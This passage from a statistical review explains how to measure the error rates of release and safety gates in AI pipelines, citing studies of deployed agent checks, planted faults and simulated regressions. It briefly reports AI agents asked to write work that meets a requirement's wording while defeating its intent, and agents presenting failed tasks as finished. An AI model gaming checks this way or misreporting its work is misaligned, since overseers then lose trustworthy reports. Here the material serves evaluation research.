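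*Finding distributions that differ, with false discovery rate control* explains that the procedure controls the false discovery rate if the p-values are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence. A gate study may not meet this condition, because checks that look for different faults can have negatively related errors if the team uses the any-risk FN rate, as the invented toxicity and privacy checks do. The procedure also needs p-values, so the team must register a null rate for every metric. Adjusting p-values doesn't add information, so if no single test has much power, the adjusted summary will usually be empty.

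### Comparing two gates on the same items

When two gates judge the same items, the items on which they agree don't show which gate is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant items, on which one gate is right and the other wrong. If the gates are equally good, each is equally likely to be right on a discordant item, so the split should resemble a series of fair coin tosses.

With *d* discordant items that all favour the same gate, the exact two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5^d. Five such items give 6.25% and six give 3.1%, so a comparison with fewer than six discordant items can't reach the 5% level, even if they all favour the same gate. At the training and alignment stage, raising the toxicity limit from 0.05 to 0.06 makes the gate miss 2 more of the 15 risky items. These are the only discordant items, so the p-value is 50%.

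Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact test too strict and recommend against reporting it. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Five discordant items that all favour one gate then give a p-value of 3.1%, which is low enough to reject the null at the 5% level. The mid-p test isn't guaranteed to keep the false rejection rate at or below 5%, but it did so in all 9,595 scenarios in the paper. A team can use the mid-p test if they register the choice in advance, because the two versions will disagree in the small samples that gate studies tend to have.

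Catapang plans to use McNemar's test to compare decisions with and without the gates. A team should run it separately for safe and risky items. Without gates, every item passes, so the invented gates improve the decision on the 40 risky items they block and worsen it on the 8 safe ones. A single test would count this as 40 to 8 in the gates' favour, giving a delayed release the same weight as a harmful one. Having no gates is also a rather easy baseline to beat. Past decisions by human reviewers, which the protocol also allows, would be a harder and more useful one.

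### When to stop collecting items

Under the protocol, the team analyses its data once it has 150 items and 40 incidents, or on a date set in advance, whichever comes first. Neither rule depends on how many errors the gate has made, so neither raises the chance of a false rejection. If the date comes first, the team has fewer items and less power, and it should recalculate the cut-offs for the numbers it has.

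Repeated testing is different. Suppose the team tests the null rate after every 30 items, stops if the result is significant and otherwise carries on. Each look gives chance another opportunity to produce a rejection. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* calculates the effect for equally spaced two-sided tests at the 5% level, using normally distributed results:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false rejection |
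|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |

Results for yes-or-no data are similar. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated five looks at sample sizes between 10 and 200 and found false rejections in 16.5% of runs. The repeated looks cause the problem. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) tested two ordinary methods for ranking language models, and both kept their error rates below 5% at a single planned look.

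Confidence bounds have the same weakness, as Pollanen warns about the exact bounds in his own procedure. A team that recalculates the upper bound on its FN rate every week and announces success the first time it falls below 10% can't claim 95% confidence.

Teams that need to watch results as they arrive can use an anytime-valid test, which keeps its false-rejection rate within the chosen limit however often they look. The one in *Bayes with No Shame* rejected a true null hypothesis in 3.1% of runs. But such a test needs more data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared language models on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found that an anytime-valid test needed 2.15 times as many items as a single planned test. For a study with 45 risky items, a single test on a planned date is the more practical choice.

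The team may stop early without any correction once the remaining items can't change the result. Suppose it plans to test 150 safe items with a cut-off of 13. If the gate has blocked 13 after 110 items, the team can stop there. A'Hern makes this point about cancer trials, and adds that stopping early affects the confidence interval because the denominator is smaller. The team can start repairing the gate at once, but it shouldn't report 13 in 110 as though it had planned to test 110 items.

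### Getting more power

Most gate studies will run short of risky items first. If the team draws items at random and 5% of them are risky, it needs about 1,560 items to get the 78 risky ones in A'Hern's table. Stratified sampling can reduce the total. The team divides its past items into groups, for example by whether an earlier review raised concerns, and draws more heavily from the groups likely to contain risky ones. It then has to weight the results by the true size of each group. The weights widen the interval, so 78 risky items from such a sample give somewhat less precision than 78 drawn at random.

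Planted faults are an even cheaper source, but the team should report the resulting FN rate separately from the rate for naturally occurring faults.

Neither method helps if the new items are near copies of each other. Bayizere had an evaluation set of 17,942 rows, but a program had generated them all from nine sentences. The gate counts distinct sentences, so it returned no verdict.

Reducing the number of primary endpoints requires no additional items. A team could name the overall FN rate as its only primary endpoint and label the rates for single stages and metrics as exploratory. The team would then need no correction for multiple tests, and all 45 risky items would contribute to the same estimate. However, the overall FN rate can be low even when the rate for one stage is high.

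A compromise is to pool the stages with a statistical model, stated in advance. In a hierarchical beta-binomial model, each stage has its own error rate, and the stages' rates come from a common beta distribution. The model moves each stage's estimate towards the overall rate, and it moves estimates from small samples further. Suppose the common distribution has a mean of 11% and carries as much weight as 20 extra items, so that each stage's count gains 2.2 misses and 17.8 correct blocks:

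| Stage | Misses in 15 risky items | Raw FN rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 3 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| Training and alignment | 2 | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Deployment | 0 | 0.0% | 6.3% |

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes such a model as an alternative to the bootstrap when a benchmark task has few questions. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) also uses partial pooling to stabilise its estimates from small samples.

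The pooled estimates depend on the assumption that the stages resemble one another. A full hierarchical model estimates the weight of the common distribution from the data, but three stages provide very little information about it, so the result depends heavily on the analyst's prior. If the data gate is much worse than the others, pooling will make it look better than it is. The team should therefore register the model and its prior, and publish the raw counts beside the pooled estimates.

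## What have measurements of real and simulated gates found?

Many papers on gates, like Catapang's, describe a design without measuring its error rates. Three papers from 2026 contain measurements. Xu compared the checks in a deployed system with what later happened to its output. Bhardwaj and colleagues planted faults and counted how many got through, and Zeloni and colleagues simulated releases whose true quality they had set.

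### Thirteen checks in a deployed agent

In the system Xu studied, a judge model reviews each build and can trigger a retry. Separately, static checks inspect the source code, and runtime checks load the build in a browser and probe it. Xu tested the runtime checks on 550 builds, 235 of them broken, and the static checks on 350 builds, half of them broken.

Xu scores each check by the share of broken builds on which it fired minus the share of acceptable builds on which it fired. The Newcombe interval for this difference combines the Wilson intervals of the two shares, so it has a sensible width even for a check that never fired. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven if firing were unrelated to whether the build was broken. Because there are 13 checks, Xu applies Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 13, the next by 12 and so on.

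The table treats some of the checks as gates. Its third row is a narrower version of the script-error check.

| Check | Fired on broken builds | Fired on acceptable builds | FN rate | FP rate | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script errors | 63 of 235 | 15 of 315 | 73.2% | 4.8% | 22.0 (16.0 to 28.3) |
| Engine metadata | 57 of 175 | 28 of 175 | 67.4% | 16.0% | 16.6 (7.6 to 25.2) |
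| Uncaught exceptions only | 39 of 235 | 1 of 315 | 83.4% | 0.3% | 16.3 (11.8 to 21.6) |
| Version pinning | 29 of 175 | 15 of 175 | 83.4% | 8.6% | 8.0 (1.0 to 15.0) |
| Manifest present | 171 of 175 | 168 of 175 | 2.3% | 96.0% | 1.7 (−2.3 to 6.0) |
| Interaction test | 50 of 235 | 73 of 315 | 78.7% | 23.2% | −1.9 (−8.8 to 5.2) |

Only two of the 13 checks, script errors and engine metadata, remain statistically significant after Holm's correction. Version pinning has a p-value of 0.035 before the correction and 0.39 after it. The interaction test fired slightly more often on acceptable builds than on broken ones.

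The script-error check is the best of the 13, but it would still make a poor gate. The Wilson interval for its FP rate is 2.9% to 7.7%, which is tolerable, but the interval for its FN rate is 67.2% to 78.4%. If 10% of builds were broken, most of the builds it blocked would be good, and 7.9% of the builds it passed would be broken, compared with 10% with no gate.

Restricting the check to uncaught exceptions lowers the difference between the two shares but makes a block much more likely to be correct. Among 1,000 builds, 100 of them broken, the restricted check would block 17 broken builds and 3 acceptable ones. A team that wants to block releases automatically without annoying its engineers might well prefer it. However, the estimated false-positive rate is based on a single false alarm. At the upper end of that rate's Wilson interval, 1.8%, the check would block 16 acceptable builds, and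 about half of its blocks would be correct.

Xu scored each check separately and didn't have the joint decisions, so the error rates of the whole suite are unknown. But a gate that blocked a build whenever any static check fired would have blocked all 175 acceptable builds in the static sample, because one of the checks fired on every one of them.

### Checks that skipped the broken builds

The harness, the software that runs the checks, skipped some runtime checks when it classified a build as unsafe to probe, and recorded each skip as a pass. In four runs, it skipped checks on between 15.6% and 16.6% of broken builds but at most 0.3% of acceptable ones. One of these runs used four runtime checks outside the set of 13 and had the same skip rate, so the cause seems to be the harness and not a particular check. Xu doesn't pool the runs in a significance test because they may share some builds.

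Skipped checks limit how low the false-negative rate can go. A check that never runs on 16% of broken builds can catch at most 84% of them, however accurate it is. The script-error check ran on every build because it monitors the page as it loads instead of probing it afterwards. It was also the only runtime check to survive the correction.

In the 550-build sample, the harness skipped 39 broken builds and 1 acceptable one. The uncaught-exceptions check fired on the same number of each. These may be the same builds, if the harness doesn't probe crashed pages, although Xu doesn't make this connection. A rule that blocked every skipped build would have caught those 39 broken builds with one false positive.

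Xu compared the output of a blank-screen detector with human labels for screenshots of 239 builds, 90 of them blank. The detector ran but missed all 90, so its observed false-negative rate was 100%, with a 95% lower bound of 96.7%.

The detector samples a sparse grid of points and fires only if they all have nearly the same colour. Blank builds tended to be darker than the others, but the two groups overlapped so much that even the best brightness threshold would have had a false-negative rate of 16% and a false-positive rate of 66%, so the team needs a detector that measures something else.

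### How far to trust the outcome labels

Xu's labels came from the system's own records, except for the screenshots. A build counted as broken if the judge rejected it or a user reported that it didn't work. It counted as acceptable if it passed the judge, was published and drew no complaints.

The labels therefore contain the judge's errors. A check that correctly finds a fault the judge cannot see may appear to raise a false alarm. An auditor also cannot easily tell which rejections were mistaken, because 32.5% of them have no recorded reason.

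Users also had less time to complain about builds from the end of the sampling window, since Xu set no fixed waiting period. Builds that passed the judge but that nobody published or complained about fit neither definition. Leaving them out may have removed borderline cases, as dropping disputed items did in the invented data set.

Xu used a convenience sample of builds from one deployment within one short window. Retried builds aren't independent, so the published intervals are somewhat too narrow. The results are good evidence that this suite contained useless checks, but not of how common such checks are elsewhere.

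### Planted faults with known labels

Bhardwaj and colleagues studied gates that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task, such as completing a privacy policy or removing a password from code. Their catalogue has 69 tasks, each with a gate that applies fixed rules without using a model.

To measure the gates, the researchers edited files that an agent had finished and a gate had accepted, producing what software testers call mutants. Some edits emptied the file, filled it with blank space or replaced its text with filler, so the mutant was certainly defective. Others left the meaning unchanged, so the mutant was still correct. The type of edit determined each mutant's label, defective or correct, before any gate checked it.

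Engineers who plant faults to test their own gate tend to think of the faults they built it to catch. The researchers therefore had a program plant the faults, and an automatic test fails if that program imports a gate or reads its source code. They acknowledge that the people who wrote the program could still be influenced by what they remember about the gates.

Five AI agents were also asked to write harder mutants. The agents saw a task's purpose but not its gate, and had to satisfy the wording of the requirement while defeating its intent. For example, one task required a test for every module, and one mutant included a test that tested nothing.

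| Mutants | Risky ones passed | 95% interval | Safe ones blocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program's edits, after repairs | 0 of 171 | 0% to 2.2% | 0 of 62 | 0% to 5.8% |
| AI agents' edits, after repairs | 0 of 38 | 0% to 9.2% | none tested | none |
| New kinds of edit, gates frozen | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | 14.4% to 35.4% | 0 of 35 | 0% to 9.9% |

The zeros in the first two rows come from gates that the researchers had already repaired using the same mutants. Before the repairs, the measurements had exposed 47 defects in gates that had passed review and shipped. Because the repaired gates were retested on the faults that prompted the repairs, the zeros show little more than that the repairs worked.

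The researchers then froze the gates and tried new kinds of edit that kept a file's structure but removed its content, such as deleting a contract's clauses but leaving its headings. This time the gates passed 14 of 60 risky mutants. Three of the 14 were legal documents with nothing under some of the required headings. The team had earlier fixed this fault in the gate for another kind of document, but hadn't applied the fix to these three.

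These figures are averages over many gates, so they are a poor guide to any single gate. The program made about three risky mutants per task, and a gate that catches all three could still have an FN rate of up to 63% by the exact bound. If each gate tends to catch all of its mutants or none, the first row has closer to 57 independent results than 171, which raises the upper end of its interval from 2.2% to 6.3%.

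Labels set by the edit can also be wrong. The gates passed 21 of 67 mutants labeled risky, but when the researchers reviewed those 21, they found that 7 were safe. For example, one task required tests with no fixed waiting times, and the edit that removed content also removed the waiting times. Excluding those 7 mutants lowered the FN rate from 31.3% to 23.3%.

That review covered the mutants the gates had passed. If some of the 46 blocked mutants were also safe, they should be removed from the FN rate's denominator too and counted as false positives. With five such mutants, the FN rate would be 14 in 55, or 25.5%, and the FP rate would no longer be zero.

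The paper also gives a practical reason to measure the FP rate. Before building the mutants, the researchers had found six defects by reading the gates' code and trying inputs by hand. The documentation listed three of the four that let bad work through, but neither of the two that blocked good work. Six cases are weak evidence, but a plausible explanation is that programmers writing a rule think about the faults it might miss and rarely about unusual but correct files it might reject.

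### The 84 mutants that nobody counted

An early version of the measurement gave much too favorable results because the analysis left out of the denominator 84 of the 233 mutants, which had no verdict. When given an empty or malformed file, 24 of the checking programs reported that they couldn't run, although they should have rejected the file. Seven tasks were left with no verdicts.

The researchers had planted empty and malformed files. If all 84 cases without a verdict were among the 171 risky mutants, the apparent FN rate covered only the other 87. Counting the missing verdicts as passes would have given an FN rate of at least 49%, and counting them as blocks could have given one close to zero.

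Xu's harness counted checks that didn't run as passes, which hid a similar problem. That rule at least keeps the broken builds in the denominator, which lowers the measured detection rate. Dropping them makes the gate look better the more often it fails to produce a result.

The measuring software had already lost some tasks because it recognised only gates that ran as commands and ignored the rest without listing them as errors or exclusions. Fixing this raised the number of tasks covered from 34 to 57. A simple safeguard is to compare the number of verdicts with the number of items submitted, separately for safe and risky items, before calculating any rate.

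### How a gate can estimate the risk of a regression

Zeloni and colleagues' gate compares a new version of a question-answering system with the current one on the same set of test cases.

For each category of test case, the gate calculates the same distribution for a version's pass rate as the Beta interval uses. It then draws random pass rates for both versions from these distributions, combines the categories, and counts how often the new version is worse by more than 3 percentage points. That share is the posterior regression risk:

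ρ = Pr(new pass rate < current pass rate − 0.03 | data)

Suppose that, in a single category of 100 cases, the current version passes 88 and the new one passes 82. The regression risk is then about 72%. The gate blocks a version if its risk is 80% or more. Under the stricter of two settings, it sends a version to manual review if the risk is at least 40% but below the blocking threshold, so this one would go to review.

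The researchers estimated the gate's error rates by simulating 1,000 pairs of versions for each situation, with fixed seeds. The current version had a 90% chance of passing a general case, 85% for a specialised one and 80% for a critical one. The new version's chances were 5 percentage points lower, the same, or 5 points higher. The researchers compared the gate with a naive one that promoted the new version unless its observed pass rate was more than 3 points below the current version's.

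| True change | Test cases | Naive gate promotes | Beta-binomial gate promotes | Sends to review | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 47.3% | 19.7% |
| 5 points worse | 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| None | 20 | 59.7% | 51.4% | 38.3% | 10.3% |
| None | 200 | 82.1% | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 points better | 20 | 76.7% | 71.5% | 24.4% | 4.1% |
| 5 points better | 200 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

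With 200 test cases, the beta-binomial gate has an FN rate of 22.2%, compared with 29.3% for the naive gate. But its FP rate is higher, at 23.8% compared with 17.9%, if either reviewing or blocking an unchanged version counts as a false alarm. With 20 test cases, the FP rates are 48.6% for the beta-binomial gate and 40.3% for the naive gate.

Most of the beta-binomial gate's improvement over the naive gate seems to come from being stricter rather than from using the data better. With 200 cases, the two error rates add up to 46.0% for the beta-binomial gate and 47.2% for the naive one. With 50 cases, the naive gate has the lower sum, 70.2% against 73.8%. Under the more lenient setting, which starts manual review at a risk of 50%, the beta-binomial gate sometimes promoted at least as many regressed versions as the naive gate. It still gives the reviewer an estimate of regression risk, which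 may be useful in itself.

The rates also depend on manual reviewers' decisions, which the simulation doesn't include. If reviewers eventually approved every version they received, the beta-binomial gate's FN rate with 200 cases would be 63.8% instead of 22.2%, and its FP rate would be 2.7%.

### Noise and assumptions in the simulation

With 1,000 replicates, the Wilson interval around the FN rate of 22.2% runs from 19.7% to 24.9%. More replicates would narrow the interval, but each regression risk also has simulation noise because the gate estimated it from only 121 random draws. If a version's exact risk were 42%, the estimate would fall below the 40% threshold about a third of the time, and the gate would promote a version it should have sent to review.

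The pass probabilities and the 5-point drop are assumptions. The drop exceeds the 3-point margin by only 2 points, so a gate often misses it even with 200 test cases. By the normal approximation, the naive gate would need about 1,100 test cases per version to reduce its FN rate to 10%. It would need far fewer if the regressions were larger.

The simulation also treats the verdict on each test case as correct. Zeloni and colleagues know this is optimistic, because when they tested language-model judges separately, even the better one was nearly uninformative on some sets of documents. If a judge recognises 85% of good answers and 85% of bad ones, a true drop of 5 points looks like 3.5 points, and the naive gate's FN rate with 200 cases rises from 29% to about 45%.

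### Observation, planted faults and simulation compared

These methods can give very different FN rates for the blank-screen detector. It missed all 90 blank builds that the agent produced. If an engineer had tested it by painting the whole screen white, it would probably have fired every time, giving an estimated FN rate of zero. A simulation would return the detection rate that its author had assumed.

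| Method | Source of the label | Main advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | verdicts and complaints | faults appear in the forms and proportions that users meet | labels can be wrong, and rare faults hardly appear |
| Planted faults | the edit | the team can make as many risky items as it likes | the mix of faults is the team's own choice |
| Simulation | the assumed probabilities | a team can vary sample sizes and thresholds over thousands of releases | it can't test its own assumptions |

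Observation is weakest for rare faults. If one build in 1,000 leaks a password, a sample of 550 will probably contain no such build. Planting the fault solves this, but the overall FN rate then depends on how many faults of each kind the team planted. To estimate the rate in normal use, the team has to weight the kinds by how often they occur naturally:

FN rate = w₁ × FN₁ + w₂ × FN₂ + …

where each w is one kind's share of naturally occurring risky items and each FN is the gate's miss rate for that kind. Suppose a gate misses 5% of empty documents and 40% of documents with headings but no content. If the team planted equal numbers of both, the FN rate would be 22.5%. If 80% of the risky documents in real use were empty, it would be 12%. Only observation can supply those weights, and only for kinds of fault that someone has noticed.

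Planted faults also test only the part of the system where they are planted. Bhardwaj and colleagues' mutants changed the agent's files, so they couldn't reveal faults in the software that runs the gates. Two AI coding agents audited that software and found that it copied the record of which gate had made a decision from the gate itself, so a gate could have supplied a false record.

Simulation is most useful for planning. Once a team has rough error rates from real or planted faults, it can simulate how often a proposed threshold and sample size would lead to the wrong decision, then repeat the simulation with less favourable rates.

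### Other studies that report error rates

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 report both error rates of a gate with an interval for each. *ZeroGate* (2026) does so for a gate that allows or refuses single actions by an AI agent. The gate wrongly allowed 0 of 1,360 actions, with an interval from 0% to 0.28%, and wrongly refused 0 of 100, with an interval from 0% to 3.7%. According to the paper, many of the test inputs came from closely related templates, so the intervals don't bound the error rates in real use.

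*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) gives the counts needed to calculate both rates for a model that reviews an agent's work at the end of a simulated customer-service task. The reviewing model passed 48 of 131 failed retail tasks that the agent had presented as finished, an FN rate of 36.6%. It rejected 16 of 92 correct ones, an FP rate of 17.4%. On a small set of airline tasks, it rejected 7 of 17 correct ones (41.2%). The retail results come from six models that repeated the same 16 tasks, so a confidence interval that treated every attempt as independent would be too narrow.

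*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) tests a rule that decides when to release an answer. At one setting, the rule released answers to 77.0% of feasible tasks and to none of the infeasible ones, where any release is an error. A looser setting released answers to 99.3% of feasible tasks and 6.7% of infeasible ones. The reported shares for infeasible tasks are all multiples of one thirtieth, so there may have been only 30 such tasks. In that case, zero observed releases would be compatible with a true release rate of up to 9.5%.

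More often, a study measures only one of the two error rates. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared the gate of a deployed food-ordering agent with human review of its conversations. In one batch, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged none of them, so the interval for its detection rate is 0% to 14.3%. A language model had described many such problems in written notes, but nobody had connected its scores to the gate. The researchers didn't measure how often the gate blocks good conversations.

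Outcomes after release are also one-sided. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has approved and merged more than 331,000 code changes. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But the system selects changes that already look low-risk, so lower rates are expected. The comparison gives neither an FP rate nor an FN rate.

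Some papers report the share of passes or alarms that were correct, which depends on the mix of good and bad items. *BRIDGE* (2026) puts an upper bound on the share of false improvements among the model updates that its gate accepts. In a pilot of *AgentEval* (2026), a system that looks for regressions in AI agents, 8 of the 23 alarms were real regressions, 3 were false positives and 12 were borderline. The share of correct alarms is 35% if the borderline cases count as false positives and 87% if they count as regressions.

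There is even less evidence for gates on whole releases of an AI product. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) planted two kinds of fault in the instructions of a system that handles support tickets, and its gate caught both on two datasets. With no misses in four risky items, the FN rate could still be as high as 53%. Schultzberg's gate sent all 183 headline changes to an A/B test, so there were no shipping decisions to score.

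Maiorano's gate gave its lowest rating to 2 of 38 runs. To confirm that these were severe regressions, he removed one of the gate's own metrics and found that the gate would then have promoted both. This shows which metric caused the rejections, but an independent reviewer would have to judge whether the two builds were unfit for release. No published study from these two years seems to measure both error rates of a gate on new model versions against independent labels.
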